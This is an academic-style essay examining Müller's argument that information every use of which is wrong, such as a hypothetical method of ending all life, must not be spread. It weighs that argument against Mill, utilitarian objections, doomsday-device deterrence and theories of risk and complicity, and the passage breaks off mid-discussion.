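# Information whose use is always wrong, and whether it must be kept from spreading

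## The argument that what must never be used must not be spread

Information ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with how people ought to make, keep, share and use information. Most of its work on dangerous knowledge is about knowledge that could do good as well as harm. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, describes the standard case, in which someone must decide whether to create or pass on scientific knowledge that people could use in both morally desirable and undesirable ways, and the risk of misuse is serious enough that it is unclear whether going ahead is permissible. Some nuclear physicists of the last century thought they were in this position, and the same worry has come up more recently over laboratory work on influenza viruses.

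A simpler case gets less attention, in which a piece of information has no good use, so that it would be wrong for anyone ever to use it. Many people will want to say at once that it would also be wrong to pass it on. The world's science academies came close to saying so in 2005, when the InterAcademy Panel, which represents them, issued a statement on biosecurity. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* records that the panel told scientists to refuse research "that has only harmful consequences for humankind", and that the academies of more than 60 countries endorsed the statement. That advice is about making new knowledge, and it leaves open what someone who already has such knowledge may do with it. The philosopher Vincent Müller has offered an argument on that point.

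### Müller's example

Müller (2006), in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, asks the reader to imagine having found a way to kill all life on Earth at a stroke. He says nothing about what the method is, and nothing in the argument depends on it. The reasoning takes up one paragraph of his paper and goes roughly like this:

1. Using the method would be wrong, whatever the user was trying to achieve.
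2. So we want to avoid its use.
3. If there is no further reason why spreading the method is desirable, then spreading it is wrong.
4. There is no such further reason, apart from the general principle that information should spread freely, and that principle is the very thing in dispute.
5. So spreading the method is wrong.

A "further reason" is a reason to spread the information that does not depend on anyone carrying out the method it describes. One candidate would be wanting to build a defence against the method. Müller writes that he does not see any such reasons, but he does not go through the candidates here or prove that there are none. A reader who thinks of a good one can therefore accept the rest of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

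The argument also needs the assumption that the method is more likely to kill everyone if more people have it. Otherwise, wanting to avoid the method's use would not be enough to condemn its spread. Müller leaves this assumption unstated, presumably because it looks obvious when a single user could kill everyone.

Müller's refusal to count the principle of free information as a further reason is fair, because it is circular to answer a proposed exception to a principle by repeating the principle. But he cannot assume that the principle is false either, and he acknowledges this in a bracketed remark. He says that he has an argument only for readers who grant that there could be reasons to doubt the principle. He has "no argument to offer, at this point" to anyone who puts freedom of information above the other values that using the method would violate.

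That probably leaves out very few people. Müller takes his statement of the principle from a charter that civil society groups prepared for the United Nations' World Summit on the Information Society. An early draft, the Heinrich Boell Foundation's *Towards a "Charter of Human Rights for Sustainable Knowledge Societies"* (2003), has the sentence in nearly the form he quotes: knowledge is the heritage and property of all humanity "and is thus free". The drafters were mainly objecting to companies that make knowledge artificially scarce in order to sell it, and they explained that free access need not mean access at no cost. They also wanted to protect personal data, and they accepted that "fundamental public interests" could justify closing government files. It is hard to imagine them insisting on publishing a way to end all life, so Müller is really arguing against a literal reading of the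 slogan.

### What counts as spreading

Müller uses "information" to mean content that could become somebody's knowledge. It can be information that something is so (information-that) or information about how to do something (information-how). The life-ending method is information-how. The fact that such a method exists would be information-that, and a person could know it without having any idea how to carry out the method. Neither form has to be expressible in words, because the look, taste or sound of a thing can be information too.

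This definition excludes much of what people do with language and computers. Giving an order, insulting someone, saying "I do" at a wedding and firing a missile over a network all convey some information, but their point is to do something else. Müller sets such cases aside because what matters morally is the deed, which the person could have done by other means.

He then distinguishes access from acquisition. Someone who steals a diary has access to the information in it, but acquires it only by reading the diary. If the thief cannot decipher the script, the thief never had access. In Müller's terminology, whoever has acquired information "has" it, whether or not they believe it. Someone who reads the life-ending method and takes it for a hoax therefore has it just as much as someone who takes it seriously, and may repeat it more freely.

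To spread information is to do anything, intentionally or not, that leads to more people having it. The finder who posts the method online spreads it, and so does the finder who leaves a notebook containing it on a train where another passenger reads it. If the notebook goes to the lost property office and nobody opens it, the finder has been reckless but has not spread the method. "Use" is less precise, since it can mean carrying out the method or drawing on it for some other purpose. The example is persuasive when "use" means carrying out the method.

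### A wrong that does not depend on anyone's rights over the information

Ethics and law already restrict many kinds of information, and Müller takes care to show that his kind is new. He surveys secrets, including private facts about people and what firms and states keep to themselves. He also covers defamation, and lies, which the law mostly tolerates unless they do a particular sort of damage, as in fraud. The survey also includes material that adults keep from children for fear of its effect on their character, and intellectual property, which is unusual because everyone may know the contents of a patent but only some people may use them.

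He argues that in all these cases, particular people have a special claim. The information is about them, they own it, or the state steps in on their behalf, as it does for children and some victims of lies. Consent is a good test, since a patient may publish her own medical file and a firm may give away its recipe without doing wrong.

No one can give that sort of consent for the life-ending method. Discovering the method does not entitle anyone to release it, and if spreading it is wrong, it is wrong for everyone. Each person the method would kill has a right not to be killed, but that is a right over their own life, not over the information, and one person could not waive it for the others.

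This difference limits how much the familiar restrictions can help Müller. He suggests that they lend his argument some support, and they do show that hardly anyone believes in unlimited freedom of information. But a defender of the principle can easily narrow it to say that information should be free unless some particular person has a right over it. That version keeps privacy, libel and patents in place but still lets the life-ending method circulate, so Müller needs the example of the method itself to argue against it.

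The new category is also narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It excludes opinions, however repellent. Müller thinks restrictions meant to protect people's character violate their autonomy, at least where nobody can be certain of the harm, and he says that no form of political censorship follows from his argument. He writes that Al Qaeda should have the right to defend its views on a website, but not to spread bomb-making guidelines there. Even information about making bombs and poisons does not fully fit the category, because he allows that they have rare justified uses.

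### Two conclusions from one example

Readers can take two quite different things away from the life-ending method, and Müller's text encourages both.

The strong conclusion, called here the step from use to spread, is a general rule. If every use of a piece of information is wrong, then spreading it is also wrong for that reason, unless some further reason favours spreading it. Müller states this rule explicitly and adds that the information nobody should use and the information nobody should spread are the same class.

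The argument from catastrophic knowledge concludes only that freedom of information has at least one limit. Catastrophic knowledge is information that would let whoever has it, with means within reach, cause harm on the scale of ending human life or all life. Such knowledge could exist, and it should not circulate, so it is false that all information should be free. Müller relies on this argument at the end of his paper, where he rejects the slogan that information must be free and disagrees with the physicist Edward Teller, who had said, "There is no case where ignorance should be preferred to knowledge". Because Teller's claim allows no exceptions, a single example can refute it.

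The example supports the modest conclusion much better than the strong one. Everyone's death is at stake in it, and that alone may explain why spreading the method seems wrong. Suppose instead that the information is a trick for cheating undetected at a village's annual quiz. Every use of the trick would be wrong, if only slightly. The strong conclusion implies that it is also wrong to describe the trick to a friend over dinner, unless the fun of the story counts as a further reason. The modest conclusion leaves the matter open. Someone who sees nothing wrong in telling the story can still hold that the life-ending method must stay secret. That person thinks spreading the method is wrong because the danger is so great, and that the wrongness of every use has little to do with it.

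The modest conclusion rules out only an exceptionless principle of free information, and is compatible with a strong presumption in its favour. Because the example is imaginary, someone could agree with Müller completely and still believe that no catastrophic knowledge exists. The example is relevant to what the right principle is, but not to whether anything now in circulation should be withdrawn.

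### Four claims about spreading

Even if the argument shows that spreading the method is wrong, three similar-sounding claims need their own support: that anyone who has the method has a duty to withhold it, that people have a duty to stop others from spreading it, and that the state may forbid its spread.

A duty to withhold can be demanding. The finder might have to lock up the notes, turn away a colleague who asks, or give up a paper that would have made their career. Müller's argument already covers locking up the notes, because he counts negligent leaks as spread, so a finder who fails to lock them up does wrong if someone reads them. His argument does not address how much the finder must sacrifice.

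Stopping other people is different again, since it means acting on someone else's wrongdoing. Writers on the ethics of biology keep these duties apart. *The dual use of research ethics committees* lists stopping research, informing public authorities and not publishing as separate items. *Taking due care* (2008), a study of what life scientists owe the public in the face of bioterrorism, tests a longer list against five criteria for preventable harm. It counts protecting access to sensitive knowledge and reporting activities of concern among the more reasonable obligations, but not preventing bioterrorism as such, which lies beyond what life scientists are responsible for. It concludes that several of the duties are reasonable, "although not unconditionally". These duties concern dual-use research, whose benefits could be lost through silence, and they might well be stricter for the life-ending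 method. Still, it would take an argument to show that a bystander who learns of someone else's plan to publish must act.

The step people most often take without noticing is from the claim that spreading information is wrong to the claim that the state should prevent it. Müller sees the gap in the case of lies, which he calls immoral while observing that few people think this enough to justify a legal ban. Yet with dangerous information he goes from saying that its spread is wrong to saying that we need to prevent it, and discusses court cases against internet providers along the way. He skips the possibility of a "right to do wrong", which *Defending the right to do wrong* defines as a right that others not interfere when one violates one's own obligations. Its main ground is the value of personal autonomy. If such rights exist, an act can be wrong even though nobody may stop it. Autonomy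 seems unlikely to protect a person who hands out the means to kill everyone else, but then the case for a ban rests on the scale of the harm, not merely on the fact that spreading the information is wrong.

Conversely, Douglas points out that believing the state should leave scientists alone does not settle what any scientist should do. A researcher who is legally free to publish still has to decide whether to publish.

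### Mill's poisons and Leonardo's diving method

The idea behind Müller's argument appears in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill used the sale of poisons to examine how far a government may restrict liberty to prevent crime. He thought a government could rightly ban the making and selling of poisons if murder were the only thing people ever wanted them for.

Real poisons, however, also have innocent and useful purposes, so a restriction that hinders the murderer hinders everyone else. Mill therefore rejected both a ban and a rule that every buyer must bring a doctor's certificate, which would make poisons expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get. He proposed a warning label and a register in which the seller enters the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the purpose the buyer gives.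 Where there was no prescription, the law might also require a witness. These measures would hardly trouble honest buyers but would make it hard for a poisoner to escape detection. Mill was wary of going further because he thought the power to prevent crime was easier to abuse than the power to punish it, since almost any legitimate freedom can look like a help to some crime.

Mill would allow a ban on selling poisons in the imaginary case where murder was the only reason anyone bought them. He objected to restrictions on the sale of poisons because they infringe the liberty of the buyer, not that of the maker or seller, and in this case a ban would take away nothing that a buyer was entitled to. This reasoning may not fully apply to information, because hardly anyone wants a poison except to use it, whereas plenty of people want to know things they have no intention of acting on. A ban on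 the life-ending method would deprive those people of something, even if it turned out to be very little.

Mill also differs from Müller in asking what the state may prohibit and in judging by what people in fact do with poisons. Müller asks what an individual may do and starts from what it would be wrong to do. Nor did Mill draw Müller's inference about speech. The closest statement in *On Liberty* is about permitted acts: "Whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do." Mill applied this to conduct that concerns only the people who engage in it, and it does not follow that whatever is forbidden to do is forbidden to explain. He also held that even a private person who sees someone evidently preparing a crime may interfere, which is a permission and not a duty.

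Three and a half centuries before Mill, Leonardo da Vinci claimed to have a method of staying under water for a long time and declined to describe it. Museo Galileo's *Water as Microscope of Nature* places the remark in the notebook known as the Codex Leicester, near his studies of swimming. In *The Notebooks of Leonardo da Vinci*, he gives his reason as "the evil nature of men", who would use the method to destroy ships from below and drown the people in them. He was willing to share another device, a breathing tube whose mouth floats above the surface on air sacks or cork, because he thought it harmless.

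People often, and rightly, cite Leonardo as a forerunner of scientists who keep dangerous work to themselves. He withheld a way of staying under water because of what he expected people to do with it. He was not relying on Müller's premise, since the method has obvious innocent uses.

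## When every use of a piece of information is wrong

Knowing how to stay under water for hours could help a diver sink a ship, but also mend its hull or recover its anchor. Müller's first premise concerns information with no such innocent uses. He writes that it "does not seem hard to show in principle" that such information could exist, but it is harder than he suggests. Some people deny that killing everyone would always be wrong, and, more importantly, the premise may be true in only one of the two senses of "use".

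### Carrying out and drawing on

Carrying out a piece of information means doing what its instructions describe. Drawing on it means benefiting from knowing it in any way, such as by selling it or building a defence. A doctor who reads about how a poison acts so that she can treat a patient draws on the information without poisoning anyone.

American judges have faced a similar ambiguity about guns. A federal statute sets a minimum sentence for anyone who "uses" a firearm during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime, but does not define the word. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that a criminal who trades a gun for drugs uses it. The dissenting justices wanted to limit the word to a gun's intended purposes, such as firing and brandishing. The majority replied that this would leave out a criminal who beats someone with the gun. But the Court has refused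 to count merely having a gun near the drugs as use, as it noted in a later case, *Watson v. United States*. Similarly, someone can have the life-ending method without using it in either sense, or can sell it without carrying it out.

If "use" in Müller's premise means drawing on the information, the premise is almost certainly false, because someone who finds a dangerous method can always do something permissible with it. They can study it to build a defence. If no defence is possible, they can still recognise what the notes describing it contain and burn them. Burning them for that reason also draws on what they say, and it is hardly wrong.

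The broad sense could also make the argument circular. Telling people about the method is one way to benefit from knowing it, since the finder might sell it or become famous by announcing it. Müller notices something similar with copyrighted texts, where making a copy can be both spreading and using. If spreading the method is one of its uses, then the claim that every use is wrong already includes the claim that spreading it is wrong.

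"Use" therefore has to mean carrying out the method, which is also the reading that makes the example persuasive. In this sense there may well be information that nobody should ever use. The permissible ways of drawing on it no longer count against the first premise, that every use is wrong, but each may be a further reason to spread the method. For example, nobody can build a defence against something that nobody will describe. The narrow sense therefore makes it harder to accept that no further reason exists.

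That does not refute Müller, because a benefit that a few experts could obtain may be a poor reason for telling everyone. But it does mean that the method could be good for something even if carrying it out is always wrong. To conclude otherwise is to switch from "use" in the sense of carrying out the method to "use" in the sense of any purpose it could serve.

### The benevolent world-exploder

Most people see no need to argue that killing everyone would always be wrong, but some moral theories imply that it could be right. One is negative utilitarianism, the name given to the philosopher Karl Popper's proposal that utilitarians should aim at the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. The best-known example comes from an opponent of the theory, R. N. Smart, whose *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) imagines a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race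 instantly and painlessly. Anyone left alive would suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. A ruler who accepted the theory would therefore have a duty to use it, and would be what Smart called a "benevolent world-exploder".

Smart meant this as an objection to the theory. He thought people would "assuredly regard such an action as wicked", and Müller relies on the same judgement. Smart also considered whether Popper could answer the objection by appealing to two other principles Popper had proposed, tolerating the tolerant and allowing no tyranny. He replied that even benevolent tyranny is bad because of the misery it leads to in the long run, and that there would be no long run after the explosion.

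A negative utilitarian can also accept the conclusion and keep the theory. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019), who is sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, argues that its usual rivals are no better off. Traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, implies that killing everyone would be right if the killer could replace them with beings whose total well-being was even slightly greater. Knutsson finds this more objectionable than what Smart's ruler does, because killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when someone puts down an injured animal to end its pain. He concludes that Smart's example gives no reason to prefer the traditional theory.

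This is awkward for Müller because it means more people ought to reject his premise. If the right act is always the one with the best total outcome, then killing everyone is right in some imaginable situation. So a strict utilitarian of either kind cannot agree that killing everyone would be wrong whatever the goal.

Utilitarians usually answer that such situations are unlikely to arise, and Knutsson reviews considerations on both sides. If only humans died, there might be more wild animals suffering and nobody left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. People with unusual values also have strong tactical reasons to accommodate what others want. On the other hand, extinction would stop humans from multiplying suffering by colonising space. Knutsson does not claim to settle which side is stronger.

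He also discusses the reply that good utilitarians would train themselves never to consider killing, since people with firm scruples tend to do better by utilitarian standards. He rightly rejects this because the killing would still be right under utilitarianism whenever it had the best outcome. The philosopher Matti Häyry has tried changing the theory instead. According to *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator*, he hopes that if negative utilitarians recognise a wider set of values, nobody will be able to use their theory to recommend ending the lives of people who suffer.

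In a footnote, Müller says that his claim could be contentious only for someone who values something above life on Earth, which would have to lie beyond physical existence on Earth, perhaps on another planet or in the Christian heaven. Müller overlooks Smart's ruler here, who does not believe in a better place. To disagree with Müller, the ruler only has to think that the suffering in people's lives matters more than everything else in them.

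Readers who are not utilitarians will find the premise easier to accept. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) describes absolutists, who hold that some acts, such as deliberately killing innocent people, are wrong whatever the consequences. The premise is obviously true for them. Kavka also mentions philosophers, including Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel, who state similar prohibitions but admit that preventing a catastrophe might require exceptions. It is hard to see how such an exception could apply here, because killing everyone is about the largest catastrophe there could be. It would apply only if killing everyone were the only way to prevent something worse, such as endless torture for all.

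So the premise is open to dispute if it covers every imaginable case, but very plausible if it covers only situations a person could have good reason to believe they were in. The dissenters also give no reason to worry less about the method, because someone who sincerely believes it would be right to kill everyone is among the last people who should have it.

### Threatening with a doomsday device

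A person might want the life-ending method only to frighten others, without ever using it. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, considered something close to this in 1960, in a passage reprinted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device "whose only function is to destroy all human life". It would be buried, perhaps thousands of feet down, and connected to a computer with hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would trigger the device. Kahn wrote that, apart from problems such as coding errors, this looked like the "ideal" way to deter a direct attack.

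Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, would have called this a use of the device. Ellsberg (1981), in *Daniel's introduction to Protest and Survive*, argues that the United States had used its nuclear weapons many times since Nagasaki, just as someone uses a gun by pointing it at another person's head, whether or not they pull the trigger. Lawyers tend to distinguish threats from use. The International Court of Justice (1996), in its opinion on nuclear weapons, quoted a United Nations resolution recalling that states must refrain from "the threat or use of force". The words "threat or" would be unnecessary if every threat were a use.

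In the terms introduced above, whoever makes such a threat draws on the information. But the builders of Kahn's machine also do most of the carrying out, since they have nothing left to do once they have built and armed it. If an attack comes, everyone dies because of what the builders did on purpose. It seems fair to say that the builders, unlike someone who only shows the blueprints as a threat, have carried out the method with a condition attached.

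Such a threat might be permissible even though setting off the device never is. Kavka's paper contains the best-known argument for a similar claim. He describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its rival would find out if it were bluffing. The nation also knows that if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people to little purpose. Most people accept that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle. He thinks the principle fails here because the intention itself can prevent the attack, and if it does, nobody ever acts on it. The nation's leaders may also have no desire to retaliate.

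In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) reports that Kavka and David Lewis treat the morality of making a threat and the morality of carrying it out as logically independent. Dworkin and David Gauthier instead hold that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Anyone who accepts this and is certain that nothing could justify killing everyone has to conclude that threatening to do so is also illegitimate.

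Kavka's argument does not cover Kahn's machine. He applies it only where the threatened harm is about as large as the harm it is meant to prevent, or smaller. Killing all of humanity in response to five bombs would not meet that condition, though it might if the attack itself would have killed everyone.

Lawrence Alexander is much more tolerant of harsh threats in *The Doomsday Machine*. He imagines a satellite that disintegrates anyone who knowingly commits a crime, even by deliberately overparking. He argues that this need not be excessive if the victims had fair warning and no right to do what they did. Kahn's device is indefensible even by this standard, because nearly everyone it killed would have done nothing wrong and could not have avoided dying.

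Kahn also rejected the device. He complained that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", and thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or give way almost to the point of surrender. He also saw that if the United States used such a device to try to forbid a longer list of Soviet actions, the Soviets would rush to build their own, and each side's list would probably begin with the other side's device. A government might therefore want such a device, but that gives it no reason to let others learn how to make one. Ellsberg, in *Omnicide*, thinks two such systems on alert against each other are far more dangerous than one.

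### Why Müller leaves out bombs and poisons

Müller leaves out bombs and poisons because he can imagine justified uses for them. He asks whether poisoning Hitler would not be a moral obligation if it were the only way to remove him from power and save many innocent people. He also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who accepts tools that have both good and bad uses but writes, "I don't like tools that only have bad uses". Müller finds this view plausible, but adds that "it requires little imagination to find good use for almost anything".

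The same goes for a real case Müller discusses, instructions on sabotaging railway lines that a banned German magazine had published. Resistance fighters in occupied Europe had good reasons to sabotage railways. Müller recommends restricting the spread of such information, because justified uses are so rare, and keeping it "in the right hands, if any".

But if one far-fetched case is enough to show that a poison has a good use, it is unclear why another, such as universal endless torture, does not show the same for the life-ending method. Müller seems to apply a stricter standard to poisons than to his own example. There may be no information that is always wrong to use if every imaginable exception counts, and more than he allows if the only exceptions that count are situations people are at all likely to face. On that looser standard, using a poison suited only to killing crowds might always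 be wrong, since hardly anyone will ever save a country by killing everyone in a stadium.

Still, Müller can point to a difference between his two examples. A poisoner can choose a victim, and so could kill Hitler and spare the people he would have killed. Someone who sets off the life-ending method kills everyone, including the people they might be trying to help, so they cannot justify it as a rescue. The only remaining defence is that everyone would be better off dead, and hardly anyone but a strict utilitarian would accept that in a situation that is likely to arise.

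Instructions for bombs and poisons are therefore dual-use knowledge, since people can carry them out for good ends as well as bad ones. Douglas compares such knowledge to a tool, such as the household cleaning chemicals that companies sell and buyers can also turn into illicit drugs. Research on oxytocin, a hormone that helps people trust one another, is also dual-use, because someone might apply the findings to manipulate people without their noticing. Douglas thinks most people would expect manufacturers to consider how buyers are likely to use their products, and that scientists should presumably do the same with their discoveries.

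Anyone who withholds dual-use knowledge has to weigh the harm they prevent against the good people could have done by putting it into practice. When putting the information into practice is always wrong, there is no such good to weigh. The life-ending method is not dual-use just because someone could draw on it to build a defence, since that person would not be carrying it out. If drawing on it were enough, all dangerous knowledge would be dual-use and the term would be pointless.

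### How finely to describe the information

Whether we judge every use of a piece of information to be wrong can depend on how we describe the information. Suppose an astronomer works out how to push large asteroids off course, a method people could use to protect the Earth. The last page of her notebook names a particular asteroid and gives the date and the push that would make it hit the Earth. Nobody could carry out that page's instructions for a good end. We can accurately describe the notebook as information about how to change an asteroid's orbit, which is dual-use, or as information about how to make that asteroid hit the Earth, which it seems nobody should ever carry out.

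Scientists sometimes draw a similar distinction between science and technology. When *Time* magazine ran a story about cruise missiles in its science section, the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin objected that this was "not science but technology and engineering", and said that the misuse of knowledge was a matter for politicians, engineers and technologists. Douglas, who quotes him, does not accept that this lets scientists ignore how others will use their work. But Guillemin is right that there is a difference of degree, because instructions for producing one particular result usually have fewer other applications than the principle behind them.

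A general principle may also have uses that nobody expected. Marie Curie told an audience at Vassar College that when she and others were working on radium, nobody knew it would be useful in hospitals. So it is rash to say that a general scientific finding will never have a good use, and much safer to say this about the astronomer's last page.

How we describe a piece of information can decide whether every use of it counts as wrong. If "some facts about orbits" is an acceptable description of the last page, then no information is ever specific enough to qualify. A description can also skew the result by including the wrongful use. Every use of "how to murder someone with a kitchen knife" is wrong, but only because the description includes murder. The instructions themselves are about cutting, and a cook could follow most of them.

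The best way to avoid both tricks is probably to describe the steps and their results without mentioning anyone's motives, and to judge what a person would actually pass on. If the astronomer can publish her method and keep back the last page, she has two pieces of information and can judge them separately. But if any competent reader could work out the last page in an afternoon, she gains little by judging it separately and faces an ordinary dual-use problem about the whole notebook. This may be the more common case, because people often reach dangerous methods through useful principles.

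### What such information must be like

Only information-how can be always wrong to carry out, because a bare fact contains no instructions. Facts can still be very dangerous. The address of a family in hiding would help the people who want to kill them, but it would also help a neighbour who brings them food. Müller mentions the discovery of a security flaw in software, which he says is not a technique but could be used for one. A hacker can exploit the flaw, and the manufacturer can fix it.

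The instructions must also lead to a wrongful result whoever follows them and for whatever purpose. It must be impossible to turn the method on a deserving target, offer it to someone who freely agrees to the result, or apply it harmlessly on a smaller scale. If the life-ending method could be set to kill only the locusts in one field, a farmer could put it to good use. Müller rules this out by stipulating that the method kills all life "at a stroke".

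Under the strict standard, the harm must be grave, though not necessarily catastrophic, because nearly any minor wrong would be permissible in some emergency. Cheating at a village quiz is normally wrong, for example, but it would be fine if a gunman were going to shoot the quizmaster unless a certain team won. A manual for abusing children is a much better candidate, even though each use might harm only one child. The astronomer's general method is not a candidate, because someone could use it to save the Earth, even though it could also be used to end human life.

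## Whether the wrong of using passes to the act of spreading

Few people would object to a criminologist lecturing on how swindlers empty pensioners' bank accounts, even though the lecture explains how to do something nobody should do. So even if an act is wrong for everyone, that does not by itself make it wrong to tell others how to do it. Telling is a separate act, usually by a different person, and must be judged separately.

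Likewise, an inventor does nothing wrong by publishing the details of a patented product, even though it is wrong for someone else to copy the product and sell it without permission.

Müller therefore needs a premise linking the claim that the hearer may not use the information to the claim that the speaker may not pass it on. He does not state one, but three are plausible. The risk premise is that it is wrong to raise the risk of a grave wrong without good reason. The complicity premise is that it is wrong to be complicit in other people's wrongs. The means premise is that it is wrong to supply a means that has no rightful use. Müller's remark that "we want to avoid use of the information" suggests that he has the risk premise in mind.

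### Raising the risk of a grave wrong

York (2020), in *The Philosopher as Moral Activist*, defends a version of the risk premise for philosophers deciding what to publish. If publishing an argument would excessively risk causing foreseeable serious harm to others, its author has a duty not to publish it, unless publishing has comparable moral benefits. Serious harm includes death, injury and the loss of basic rights. York is thinking of arguments that change readers' minds about what is right, such as a defence of eating meat. A method only enables readers to do something, but the principle depends on the danger to other people, so it should apply to methods too.

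York has good reasons for judging publications by the risk they carry rather than the harm they cause. In one of his cases, Petra publishes an argument for animal rights, and a reader comes to believe the opposite because she hates the typeface. Animals suffer as a result, but Petra could not have foreseen it and did nothing wrong. In another case, Petra wrongly defends eating meat, but her reader has already changed her diet after reading the same argument by someone else. Petra's article makes no difference, yet York thinks the risk she took may be enough to make publishing it wrong. By this reasoning, someone who posts the life-ending method online acts wrongly as soon as they post it, even if nobody ever tries it.

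The risk premise requires some way of comparing costs and benefits. Let Δp be the amount by which spreading the information raises the probability that someone carries it out, H the harm if someone does, and B the benefit of spreading it. On the simplest way of weighing these, spreading the information is wrong when

Δp × H > B.

Suppose publishing the life-ending method raises the probability of its use by one in a billion. About eight billion people would die if someone used it, so publishing it adds eight expected deaths, before counting animals or future generations. The benefit would have to outweigh that harm. For the quiz-cheating trick, H is one spoiled evening. If telling a friend about it adds a one-in-ten chance that someone cheats, the expected harm is a tenth of a spoiled evening, and an entertaining story might well be worth that.

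Dividing the benefit into two parts, B = B₁ + B₂, shows what difference it makes that every use is wrong. B₁ is the good that people could rightly do by carrying out the information, and B₂ is any good that does not depend on anyone carrying it out. B₁ can be large for dual-use knowledge, but it is zero if carrying out the information is always wrong. If there is also no other reason to spread the information, B₂ is zero too, and spreading it is wrong whenever Δp × H is greater than zero. Even one chance in a trillion would be enough, so nobody would have to estimate the probability or the harm.

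This makes Müller's argument look powerful, but it also means that the argument depends on there being no benefit at all. If there is any benefit, it matters how likely the information is to be used and how much harm its use would do. And the benefit is rarely exactly zero. People who pass on information usually enjoy doing so, and their listeners may be glad to know it. In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013, edited by Rappert and Selgelid), Douglas leaves open whether new knowledge should count as a benefit apart from its applications, because this depends on whether knowledge has intrinsic value. If knowledge always has some intrinsic value, the benefit is never zero.

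This hardly matters for the life-ending method, since the pleasure of sharing an interesting fact would not justify even a tiny risk to everyone alive. It matters much more for minor wrongs. The risk premise therefore best supports the step from the wrong of using to the wrong of spreading when the harm is very large, and in those cases its support comes mostly from the size of the harm.

The premise gives no support when nobody would use the information. Suppose an engineer works out how to break up the Moon with a machine that would take all the factories on Earth ten thousand years to build. Breaking up the Moon would presumably be wrong, but nobody is going to do it, so Δp is zero and publishing the design endangers no one. Under Müller's rule, publishing it would still be wrong unless the readers' amusement counted as a further reason. Anyone who agrees must object to publication for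 some reason other than risk.

In York's own formula, a publication is immoral if P(h) ≥ x, where P(h) is the probability of serious harm and x is a threshold between 0 and 1. He does not give a value for x, but suggests it is probably the same as for other unacceptable risks. When the benefit is zero, a threshold is more lenient than weighing harm against benefit, because it allows people to ignore very small risks. To condemn spreading the life-ending method at any probability of harm, Müller would need x to be close to zero when everyone's life is at stake. York allows for this, since he says x might change with the severity of the harm.

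Douglas, in the same collection, discusses several objections to deciding such questions by expected value. There may be no adequate scale for ranking the outcomes, the people calculating it may be biased, and it may be rational to be more averse to risk than the calculation allows. He does not settle whether these objections succeed, but suggests using expected value unless there is a reason not to. That seems sensible here too. Bias is a particular worry when the person estimating the benefit of publishing would also become famous for it.

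### The free choice of another person

Someone who posts a dangerous method could object to this calculation. If people die, it will be because somebody else freely decided to kill them. On this view, the harm should count only against the person who used the method, not the person who spread it.

In *Free Speech and Hate Speech*, the political theorist Jeffrey Howard (2019) rejects a defence of this kind, that people who incite violence are not to blame for it because their listeners are fully responsible for their own decisions. He argues that the speaker can be to blame for the incitement and the listener for giving in to it, and that the listener's guilt does not reduce the speaker's. Following the philosopher Victor Tadros, he suggests that causing an innocent person's death through someone else's wrongdoing may be worse than killing them oneself, because it brings more wrongdoing into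 the world.

York adds that if harm carried out by a third party never counted, it is unclear how any speech could do direct harm. Even Mill, who gave speech so much protection, thought someone could deserve punishment for telling an excited mob that corn dealers starve the poor.

These replies are about incitement, and a person can post a method without encouraging anyone to use it. Howard (2018) describes a broader duty in the *British Academy Review*. He thinks we owe it to innocent people not to say things that risk inspiring others to harm them, unless we have a compelling reason. Instructions seldom inspire anyone, but they can endanger the same people, and it would be odd if those people had a claim against a speaker who strengthens an attacker's resolve but none against one who supplies the method. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's distinction between giving people reasons to act and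 giving them the means counts, if anything, against the person who gives instructions. Howard seems to agree that his view extends this far, since *The Ethics of Social Media* (2024) includes bomb-making recipes in its list of wrongful speech.

Douglas answers a similar defence from arms manufacturers, who may claim that they need not consider how people will use their weapons because they neither intend the misuse nor are directly responsible for it. He accepts that these facts may somewhat weaken the obligation to consider likely uses, but says most of us still think it exists, at least in some cases. Uncertainty does not remove the obligation either. A government deciding whether to let its manufacturers sell weapons to rebels in a civil war cannot ignore what the rebels are likely to do with them, however hard that is to predict.

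The comparison with arms sellers shows that people who supply dangerous things should think about how others will use them, but not that they should always refuse to supply them. A manufacturer might consider the risks carefully and then rightly sell to a well-run police force. Posting the life-ending method is harder to defend, because the person posting it cannot choose who reads it and no reader could rightly carry it out.

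In another respect the comparison is too harsh on people who spread information. A gun is ready to fire, while instructions may be useless without rare materials and years of training. Müller himself thinks such practical obstacles, not a lack of information, have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. But if anyone who learns the life-ending method can carry it out with readily available means, telling people how to do it removes the last obstacle.

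So the fact that somebody else would do the killing is no defence. The user's free choice affects how likely the killing is, since most people who learned the method would never want to use it, but Δp already includes that effect. Reducing the harm as well because the user is to blame would count the user's choice twice.

### Complicity in other people's wrongs

The complicity premise seems to fit Müller's conclusion better than the risk premise does, because it treats spreading information as taking part in the wrong of using it. Howard defines complicity causally, so that people are complicit if what they do, or fail to do, wrongly and foreseeably risks contributing to wrongs that others commit. A taxi driver who takes a passenger to a nightclub is not complicit if the passenger unexpectedly kills someone in a fight there. An arms vendor who sells to a tyrant is complicit in the killings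 that follow if the vendor knew or should have known what the weapons were for, even if the vendor does not share the tyrant's aims.

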